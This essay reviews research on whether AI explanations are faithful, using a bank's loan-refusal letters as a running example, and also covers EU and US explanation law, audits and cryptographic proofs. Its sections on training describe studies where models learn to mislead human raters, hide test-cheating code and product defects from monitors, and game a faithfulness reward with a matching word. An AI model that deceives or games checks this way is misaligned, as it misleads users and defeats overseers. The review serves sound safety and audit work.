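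Satisfaction ratings can also miss a real improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an AI agent, saw examples of how its behaviour had changed, and decided whether to let it act for them. Examples chosen to show a clear contrast led to the best results, but satisfaction with them averaged 4.90, not significantly different from 4.61 for random examples. A provider that relied on satisfaction scores would have had little reason to choose the better examples.

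### What to record instead of approval

To find out whether explanations help people, a tester should record the decisions people make with them. The test needs cases where the tester knows the correct decision, including enough where the AI is wrong, and a comparison group that sees no explanation. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer shows whether it changed their minds, although asking first may affect the result.

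The report should then state how often people followed right recommendations and how often they followed wrong ones. In the loan officer example, these rates are 80% and 40% without explanations, 90% and 70% with persuasive ones, and 90% and 20% with evidence. The gaps are 40, 20 and 70 points, so ranking by gap correctly puts the persuasive explanations last. A provider could still inflate the gap by testing only with errors that anyone would notice, such as an approved applicant with no income and huge debts, so an independent tester should choose the cases. The tester should also record how long people spent on each explanation and whether they opened the evidence, because the tester can't learn much about an explanation's content from people who ignored it.

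Even a large gap would measure only what Sun calls utility, or whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. An explanation can do that without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights can.

To find out whether ratings reflect faithfulness, a tester could use a model known to refuse applicants because of their postcode, much as Zaman and Srivastava used models with edited beliefs. One group of readers would rate a letter that gives the postcode as the reason, and another would rate an equally well-written letter that gives income. If the income letter were rated at least as highly, the rating would be useless as a transparency score. That result is likely, since most people would find income the more reasonable explanation.

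Readers would have a better chance of telling a true letter from a false one if the bank gave them evidence about the decision itself. The letter could include the results of resubmitting the application with one detail changed. For example, it could report that the model approved the application in 4 of 50 runs with a higher income and in 46 of 50 with a different postcode. An applicant who had been told the reason was low income could then see that income was not the main obstacle. A tester could measure how often readers given such results tell the true letter from the false one, or ask them to predict the model's decisions on new applications.

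Clarity ratings are still useful, because an applicant can't act on a letter she doesn't understand. The bank should publish them as clarity ratings, separately from any transparency score. If it averaged the two, a false explanation could still score well if it was clearly written.

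## What happens when a model is trained on the score

A bank that can score its letters can also train its model to write letters that score higher. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Transparency scores are vulnerable to this because each one tests only a consequence of faithfulness. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a false letter that passes the test gets the same reward as a true one. Hsia and colleagues deliberately built their wrapper to inflate deletion scores, but a model can learn a similar trick through trial and error in training without anyone intending it.

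### Training on approval

Developers already train most chatbots on one such measure, human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers more convincing without making them more correct in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge it. In another, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the story questions, depending on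 the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers about the stories, up from 41.0%. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that GPT-4o rated 86% to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose above 70%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In a reply published with the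 critique, Wen's team say that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that real raters often have no time to check long documents.

The critique greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the fault it describes is unavoidable when people rate explanations of decisions. A rater who has the story can check an answer about it, but having the complete application doesn't let her check a refusal letter in the same way, because the application doesn't show whether the postcode decided the outcome.

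Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied this case in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave a small Llama model maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. A reward model scored correct answers highly, but marked them down if the reasoning admitted using the book. Keeping only the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each problem raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that admitted using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%.

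Training on the reward model's preferences had a similar effect in most comparisons. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and the explanation didn't acknowledge the cue. On the maths problems, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 27.2% to about 34% with each of two reward models. In a second task, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a person in a given profession without relying on stereotypes. There the share rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with one reward model but fell to 9.8% with the other, so the effect depends on which responses the reward model scores highly.

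They tried to fix this by giving the reward model the missing information. They ran each question again without the cue, and if the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the cue. In the pronoun task, this cut the figure from 25.0% to 7.5% or 11.7%, depending on the exact rule for adding the sentence. On the maths problems, it made almost no difference.

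### Rewarding mentions that match influence

A developer can also train on a faithfulness score itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the phi-CCT into a reward. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether it changed the model's decision (I = 1 if it did, 0 if not) and whether the explanation mentioned it (M = 1 or 0):

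Reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that he did it to be helpful. When the tester inserts "secretly" into the story, the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take the credit. The new explanation earns the reward only if it mentions "secretly". If the word had not changed the answer, the explanation would earn the reward only if it left the word out.

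The researchers made sure that half the insertions in the training data were influential. A model that mentioned everything, or nothing, would therefore earn the reward only half the time and have a correlation of 0. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using either random words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For each decision the model wrote 16 explanations, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely. These are the phi-CCT scores:

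| Insertion and model | Before training | After training | After training, on new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The scores rose substantially in all four cases on questions like those in training. Cheah and colleagues also call the improvement on new question sets consistent, but the last column supports that only for opinions. With random words, almost none of the improvement carried over to new question sets.

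Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was even weaker. After training on opinions, Llama's score on random words rose from 0.048 to 0.178. After training on random words, its score on opinions rose only from 0.038 to 0.057. Qwen didn't improve noticeably in either direction. The paper's discussion mistakenly attributes the 0.178 to training on random words, and on that basis suggests that this training taught Llama a general rule about disclosing influences, which the paper's results table doesn't support.

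Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model might game the score. The first was copying large parts of the question into the explanation to include the inserted word, but explanations did not share significantly more of their words with the question after training. The second was saying as little as possible to avoid needless mentions. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they omitted the insertion, and the researchers acknowledge that this could leave out context useful to a reader.

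One of their examples shows a third trick, which is to use the inserted word in the explanation without saying that it changed the answer. The question was what Remy would do next after "cutting to the chase", and one option was to give directions in an organised fashion. Inserting the odd word "tutorially" into that option made Llama switch to another answer. The trained model's explanation said that Remy would want to be concise, without worrying about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion". This received the full reward because the program only checked for the word.

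The researchers also trained copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The copies learned to do this for familiar kinds of question, but their explanations still left out the influential words. The models in the CHIVE experiments also learned to predict their own behaviour more readily than to explain it. Models seem to need separate training to recognise an influence and to disclose it.

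### Rewarding explanations that help a predictor

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on a forecasting test instead. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), repeats this loop up to six times:

1. Take a question with a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and a copy of the question without it.
2. Have the model reason and answer both.
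3. Show a second model, the predictor, the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to forecast the answer to the other question.
4. If the forecast is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to state the cue's influence more openly, with up to ten attempts to make the forecast right.
5. Train the model to make reasoning that led to right forecasts more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely. Reasoning that made the difference between a right and a wrong forecast gets extra weight.

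The loop rewards a model for correctly reporting that a cue changed its answer and for not citing a cue that had no effect. It doesn't discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the offence minor. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

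Training produced large gains on planted cues. Hase and Potts measured them with the G-mean, the square root of OpenAI's g-mean² score, which rewards catching the cases where a cue mattered and clearing those where it didn't. The G-mean rose by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor caught 87% of the influenced answers after training, up from 12%, while its false alarms stayed below 3%. Describing the test to a model in the prompt helped about a third as much as training.

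On general questions, the gain was only about 2 points. A language model wrote the counterfactuals for these questions, for example by changing a mixture of minerals to a mixture of gases, or "most" to "least". Even 2 points overstates the improvement in the reasoning, because on two of the four question sets, forecasts improved just as much for a predictor that saw only the model's answer. The model's answers on those sets must have become easier to predict. On the other two sets, the advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. The training didn't help at all on a fifth set, of general-knowledge questions.

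CST also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the question that marks one option as incorrect. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as ordinary cues did (18% of the time, compared with 22%). But CST raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary ones. The model was trained on the same four cues it was tested on, so lack of practice can't be the reason. It learned the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect a general difficulty with negation. This failure matters for a bank because banks often refuse applicants over a detail that counts against them.

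### Rewarding informative reasoning

Both of those methods need a tester to choose what to change in the input. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed a reward that doesn't. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does, a quantity known as conditional mutual information. Their later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), uses it as a separate stage of training. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each one earns:

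Reward = (1 / length of the output) × [ln p(output after its own reasoning) − ln(average p(output after each of the reasoning texts))]

Suppose the bank's model writes four reasoning texts about one applicant, and after one of them it refuses her. The probability of a refusal is 0.9 after that text and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 after the others, for an average of 0.5. If the refusal counts as one word, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If all four texts were so vague that a refusal was equally likely after each, the reward would be ln 1 = 0.

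Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for texts that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also add a penalty when the model changes which output follows from a given text. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving words private meanings.

The first tests of the method used models with damaged reasoning. One had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to keep this out of its reasoning. A monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4% of these programs before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, with false alarms at 3.9%. Another model had learned to hide product defects from customers. After the training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%.

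Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains in these two tests. When the researchers rewarded only length in the programming test, the monitor caught just 3.9% of the cheating programs, although the texts were about as long as those the method produced. Copying the answer into the reasoning doesn't explain the gains either, because removing the copied answers hardly changed the results. The method also made unsafe replies easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

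The reward still doesn't measure what an applicant wants to know. The earlier paper proves that shared information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. If the bank's model writes "her income is too low" before every refusal and "her income is adequate" before every approval, the reward reaches its maximum, even if the applicant's postcode determines which sentence the model writes.

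### Disclosing only what the test covers

Training can teach a model to disclose only the factors in its training tests. The weak transfer between random words and opinions is one sign of this. Hase and Potts found another when they moved the cue into the second question, so that the explanation had to describe in advance how a cue would affect the model. The model had no information about which cue the tester would use, so its explanation was a guess. If it discussed a comment marking the right answer, for instance, but the second question contained a professor's opinion, the explanation was useless to the predictor.

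Training a model to disclose some factors can also make it disclose similar ones. Hase and Potts held six cues back from training, and the G-mean on those cues still reached 81% in one experiment. But the held-back cues were hints about the answer, like the ones used in training. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and the general counterfactuals.

In the bank's case, training on postcodes might also improve disclosure of street names but might do nothing for surnames or a foreign-sounding employer. If an auditor then tests only postcodes, the model's explanations will look candid. The auditor should therefore test kinds of factor that the developer did not use in training, so the developer must reveal which kinds it used.

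### Wording that suits one predictor

A trained model may also learn which phrases raise its score with the particular program or model that grades it. "Tutorially" shows how this can happen with a word search. Language models are harder to fool this simply, but they also have tendencies that a trained model may exploit. CHIVE training produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, so a developer who tested only with a weak predictor would have reported a success.

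The risk is greater when the reward comes from a monitor that looks for bad behaviour. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* points out that a model trained to avoid writing problematic reasoning may learn to hide it and keep behaving badly, though earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on how often this happens. Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reward a model for a monitor's accuracy brought only limited gains, some of them specific to that monitor.

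Their own reward uses no outside monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what any particular reader will accept. They also had three language models from different companies score one model's reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. All three sets of scores improved by between 0.18 and 0.19 points. This is good evidence that the gain wasn't tuned to one judge, although all three may give higher scores to the same kind of text. Hase and Potts trained with two different predictors and got large gains on planted cues with both. A stricter test would train with one predictor and score with the other, or with people.

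### Decisions that change to fit the explanation

Training can make an explanation accurate by changing how the model decides, without changing the explanation. If the bank's model always gives income as the reason and training makes it stop using postcodes, the same letter goes from false to true. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between "revelation", where a model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, and "replacement", where the reasoning and the behaviour both change. Their reward is no higher for one than for the other.

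In the programming test, much of the effect came from correct programs replacing cheating ones. The share of cheating programs fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of correct ones rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The researchers also swapped reasoning texts between the original and trained models. The original model could already write correct code when given the trained model's reasoning, so training had mainly made the model produce that kind of reasoning more often.

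Decisions can also become simpler. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary training on problems with checkable answers sometimes made reasoning easier to monitor, even though the training didn't reward monitorability. The paper attributes this mostly to the models' reasoning becoming narrower and more predictable.

Whether this counts as gaming depends on what happens to the decisions. These invented figures show two ways that training could raise the bank's mention rate from 10% to 50%:

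| | Before training | After, if decisions change | After, if letters change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that the postcode altered | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Letters that admit it | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Mention rate | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Letters that hide it | 90 | 10 | 50 |

The middle column is better for applicants, because the postcode affects fewer of them and only ten get a misleading letter. It isn't gaming either, because the letters are more faithful overall. But the model discloses the postcode's influence in only as many letters as before, and there is no reason to expect that it would disclose the influence of surnames if it began to rely on them. The bank could correctly report better decisions, but not that the model had learned to disclose what influences them.

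Simpler decisions can also be worse. A model that refused everyone who earned less than £2,000 a month would be easy to explain. A predictor could forecast its decisions perfectly, so the model's NSG would be 1. But it would also refuse a pensioner with a small income and large savings, whom the more complicated model might have approved. The letter explaining her refusal would be truthful, but the bank would have raised its score by making a worse decision about her.

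Some rewards could make a model's decisions worse in ways that give it more to disclose. In CST, an explanation usually gets the extra weight only when a cue has changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that setting this weight too high could make the model more susceptible to cues. They chose a value that kept susceptibility roughly constant in their larger models, and note that a lower value could reduce susceptibility while making the forecasts more accurate.

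The informativeness reward has a similar weakness in principle. A model that always refuses an applicant earns none of this reward, however honest its reasoning, because the reasoning can't add information about a decision that was already certain. If the model approved her in half its runs, refused her in the rest, and stated its choice in the reasoning each time, it would earn about ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The penalty on private meanings wouldn't prevent this, since it doesn't restrict which reasoning the model writes. Anwar and colleagues don't report this behaviour, but a bank using the reward should check that similar applicants get consistent decisions.

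A developer who trains on a transparency score should therefore also publish how good the decisions were before and after training, and how often each tested factor changed them. Hase and Potts report that CST usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. Cheah and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Before training began, they also labelled which insertions were influential, and they warn that some of their gain may come from decisions shifting towards those labels.

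A developer can rule out decisions shifting to suit the explanations by leaving the decision-maker unchanged and training a separate model to explain it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses feedback from counterfactual tests to train a language model to describe why a reward model prefers one response to another, and reports more faithful explanations for several reward models. When the same model has to both decide and explain, the developer can partly rule out such shifts by also computing the score on only the applications where training left the model's decisions the same, both with and without the change.

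## Who computes the score: providers, auditors and the law

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting everyone wants the same thing, as when a company and its doctors improve a system for detecting skin cancer. A setting is adversarial when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. For example, an applicant refused by a bank wants to know whether she can challenge the decision, and the bank would usually prefer that she didn't challenge it. They argue that most situations in which people ask for an explanation are adversarial, while much of the technical research assumes cooperation.

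### The bank's choice of explanation

Their argument has four premises:

1. The bank expects the applicant to use its explanation against it. It therefore has no incentive to reveal how the model works, and some incentive to make the refusal look incontestable.
2. A complicated model has no single true internal reason for a decision. Any method of finding one must first settle what counts as a reason.
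3. Plausible methods give different explanations of the same decision, and nobody can show that one is more correct than another.
4. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the data, so it can choose the explanation that suits it.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that the bank's own explanation can't hold the bank to account.

They support the argument with small experiments on standard datasets. In one, they used four methods to explain the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP, which relies on the same credit-sharing mathematics as CC-SHAP, gave a large weight to the first of the 12 inputs. DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. If an applicant would have got the loan either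 with €10,000 more income or with a different postcode, both explanations are true, and the bank can send her only the one about income.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. Two diabetes models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

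Some methods also compare the applicant with a reference group, which the bank selects. Suppose a simple model gives one point for each £1,000 of monthly income and two points for a favoured postcode. The applicant earns £2,000 and lives in an unfavoured postcode. For a model that just adds up points, SHAP calculates:

Contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value in the reference group)

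If the average income is £3,000 in both groups below, and 80% of all applicants live in favoured postcodes, the results are:

| Reference group | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 × (2 − 3) = −1.0 | 2 × (0 − 0.8) = −1.6 |
| Applicants from her own postcode | 1 × (2 − 3) = −1.0 | 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

The postcode is the main reason in the first row and not a reason at all in the second, although the model and the decision are the same. Other researchers have shown that a provider can produce innocent-looking explanations even for a deliberately biased system.

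Bordt and colleagues studied tables of data and mathematical explanation methods. The bank has at least as much freedom when a language model writes its letters, because each draft can be different. Even if 90% of drafts disclosed the postcode's role, a bank that generated 16 of them would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of getting at least one that didn't. A bank could also choose among transparency scores, for example by classifying its letters in all three of Young's ways and publishing the highest result.

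### How far the argument goes

Some explanations can be shown to be false, so the premise that no explanation is more correct than another is too strong. If a model decides only by postcode, a letter that blames income is false, and anyone who can resubmit the application with a higher income can show that the decision stays the same. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can check whether explanations are consistent with the decisions and can rule out explanation methods that ignore the model. Their argument is stronger when explanations are true but selective. If income and postcode both affect the decision, the bank can give only the less embarrassing reason without writing anything false.

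A regulator could narrow the choice by fixing the method, settings and reference group in advance. But the bank would still choose the model, and an examiner would struggle to argue that one accurate model was a worse choice than another.

The two sides' interests may not be entirely opposed. Bordt and colleagues concede that someone who needs to keep another person's trust for many years has a reason to give correct explanations. Most refused applicants deal with the bank once, but a regulator deals with it repeatedly. If somebody could detect false letters, fining the bank for them would give it a reason to write true ones.

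Bordt and colleagues go further, saying that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, since changing the postcode on 1,000 applications reveals more about the effect of postcodes than reading 1,000 letters. But the applicant can't query the model, so she needs the letter to find out whether, for instance, the bank recorded her income wrongly. If the law entitles her to the real reasons, the examiner also has to compare the letters with the decisions to check whether the letters give those reasons.

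Another option is to forbid black-box models in such settings and require models simple enough for people to read. Bordt and colleagues expected these simpler models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

In 2022, it was still unclear whether EU law gave people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that, unlike the articles, is not legally binding. Bordt and colleagues thought the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) would have to settle the question.

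The European Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit rating (*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF). The court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen). According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The explanation must also enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

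The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. A sensible reason that the system never used would not qualify, even if it satisfied the customer. The court also suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. There may be more than 100 of these, so the bank could still choose a convenient one. But if it left out the postcode, the applicant would not learn that the model had used it, and the explanation would fail the test the IDPC describes.

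The company does not have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two interests. This gives an outside body a chance to compare the explanation with the system. The court's ruling set no score or error rate for this comparison.

### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

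The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as reproduced by the EU's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

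GDPR's special rules for automated decisions cover decisions made solely by a machine. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, also covers decisions a loan officer makes based on a model's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone the Act's main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, records the change in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally began to apply on the Act's general date, 2 August 2026.

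In practice, a refused applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the sections deferred until December 2027, as the Irish law firm William Fry confirms in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Until then, the bank can argue that its model isn't legally high-risk. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the Parliament and Council deferred the duties in Chapter III but not the remedies in Chapter IX.

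Article 111(2) creates a bigger obstacle for her. It exempts systems from all but the Act's prohibitions if they were already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly from that date. On the natural reading, that covers any credit model the bank uses today. The exemption has no end date for a private bank that leaves the design unchanged, while systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court could read the provision differently, because it refers to a single date for Chapter III and the chapter has several.

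Even when Article 86 takes full effect, it will be unclear how much a letter must disclose. A bank might call income and debt the "main elements" and leave out the postcode. The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, asked for guidelines in January 2026 in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*. BEUC argues that the standard from the phone case should also apply under the AI Act, and that an explanation should reveal enough for a person to recognise a breach of her rights and complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to send explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain a decision. These proposals would help applicants get explanations, but a regulator would still need a way to check whether the explanations were true.

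### The American credit rule

US credit law is more explicit about omissions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal. Under its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". When a lender uses a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that cited income when the postcode had decided the case would therefore break the rule by giving an inaccurate reason and omitting the principal one.

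The commentary also addresses the choice of reference group. A lender using a points system can select as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. It can use another method if the results are substantially similar. In the example above, comparing the applicant only with people from her own postcode would fail this test, because the result is so different from a comparison with everyone.

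The rule works well for a scorecard that adds up points, since the lender can see which factors lowered the applicant's score most. A language model has no such list of points, so the lender would have to find the factors by experiment. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary contains no numerical test of accuracy.

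### Standards without a pass mark

Among technical standards, IEEE 7001 (2021), which covers the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest in form to a transparency score. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. A system reaches a higher level by offering more, for example an explanation of its latest action when a user asks for one. The levels describe the kind of information available but don't measure how often it is correct.

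The US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closer to faithfulness in NISTIR 8312, also from 2021. One of its four principles is "explanation accuracy", meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process behind it, but the document sets no threshold. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification, describes methods of explanation and the purposes they suit, but doesn't set a pass mark either. Official European standards to help companies comply with the AI Act were late, which the Parliament and Council gave as one reason for the deferral.

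*An objective metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2023) proposes the Degree of Explainability (DoX), a score that estimates how well a text answers basic questions, such as what, why, how and who, about each aspect of its subject. Software extracts statements from the text, language models search them for answers, and the results are averaged over the aspects. In experiments on healthcare and finance systems with more than 190 participants, people could use higher-scoring explanations more effectively.

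Sovrano and Vitali discuss DoX as a cheaper alternative to user studies for assessing legal compliance. They start from a list of what the law may require an explanation to contain, including the main features behind the decision and the logic of the model. DoX could help an auditor notice that a letter had left out one of these topics. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true. Sovrano and Vitali separate explainability from truth and note that high-quality explanations can be false. A detailed letter about the applicant's income could therefore score higher than a single sentence that correctly gave her postcode as the reason.

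AI developers publish system cards describing their tests of new models, but these don't fill the gap either. Anthropic had no viable faithfulness test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's g-mean² measures monitorability instead. Even a good faithfulness score from the developer wouldn't cover the bank's own prompt or any retraining, so somebody would still have to test the bank's version.

### An audit with undisclosed cases

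An outside auditor can do this with fairly limited access. In what Bordt and colleagues call the minimalist scenario, the auditor knows which variables the system uses, can submit hypothetical applications, and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor sees neither the source code nor the training data, which avoids most disputes over trade secrets. If the bank refused even this access, applicants could pool their letters, but two real applicants seldom differ in only one detail.

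The auditor should choose the factors to test and keep them secret until the tests are over. Suppose there are 20 plausible factors, and the bank has trained its model to disclose five of them. If the auditor tests four factors that the bank suggested, the letters may look perfect. If the auditor picks four of the 20 at random, the chance that the model was trained to disclose all four is about 0.1%. A bank that trained its model to disclose 15 factors would escape detection 28% of the time, but its letters would then disclose most of the factors that might matter.

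The selection shouldn't be entirely random, because some factors are more likely to cause harm. An auditor could always include those that discrimination law covers, along with close substitutes such as surnames and postcodes, and choose the rest at random. Once the results are published, the bank can train on the cases, so the next audit needs new ones.

The auditor should also submit the test applications itself, rather than send the bank a list and get a spreadsheet back. The applications should go through the same system that real applicants use, including its prompt, its filters and any step that chooses among several drafts. Otherwise the bank could run the tests on a more candid version. The bank could easily detect a burst of near-identical applications, much as Hsia's wrapper detected altered film reviews. Spreading the tests over several weeks and mixing them with ordinary applications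 would make special treatment harder.

Finding small effects takes many applications. If about half of applicants are approved, an auditor comparing two separate groups needs about 2,450 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference in approval rates at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two versions of the same application usually takes fewer. An audit of 100 applications could detect that a bank refuses nearly everyone from one postcode, but it would probably miss effects as small as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

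Before the tests begin, the auditor should also file a plan with a regulator, listing the scores, the judge models and the rules for excluding cases. Neither the auditor nor the provider could then drop an unfavorable score after seeing the result. The published report would give several scores with their ranges, because reporting only one would again let them choose which score to publish.

The bank might still choose the auditor. If it can hire any of ten firms and expects to hire again next year, each firm has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could assign the auditor and charge the bank for the work. EU law already provides part of what this would require. Under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises the market. If the documents aren't enough, these bodies can ask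 that authority to organise technical tests. The uncertainty over dates affects this power too.

With access to the source code and training data, an auditor could also look for code that treats suspected test cases differently, and could retrain the model with other settings. Even then, as Bordt and colleagues point out, one decision may have several reasonable explanations, and the code doesn't show which of them the bank should have sent.

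An audit of 5,000 invented applications also can't establish whether one real applicant's letter was true. To investigate her complaint, the auditor would have to rerun her application many times on the version of the model that refused her, first unchanged and then with one detail altered. The bank would need to have kept that version, the prompt and her original data.

### What a cryptographic proof can add

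The bank could pass an audit with one model and use another for its customers. Cryptography can detect this. The bank publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from all the model's weights. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it. For each decision, the bank also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers in it. The proof can show that the model with the published fingerprint, given this application and the agreed prompt, produced this refusal and this letter.

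If the auditor tested a model with the same fingerprint, the applicant would know that the results apply to the model that refused her. A proof can also show that the bank used the agreed explanation method, settings and reference data, which removes some of the choices that Bordt and colleagues describe. The bank could still generate 16 drafts of the letter and send the most convenient one, unless the rules fixed the random numbers used in writing it and the proof covered them.

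The letter can still be false even when the calculation is genuine and the proof is valid, for example if the model refuses applicants because of their postcode and then writes about their income. The proof also doesn't show that the bank entered the applicant's income correctly, or that a loan officer followed the model's recommendation. Unless the bank has to provide a proof for every decision, it could use the approved model for some applicants and a different one for the rest.

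Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the model, and large language models are already expensive to run. An alternative that needs less computing is a secure chip that signs a statement of which model it ran. The applicant would then have to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware, and the signed letter could still be false.
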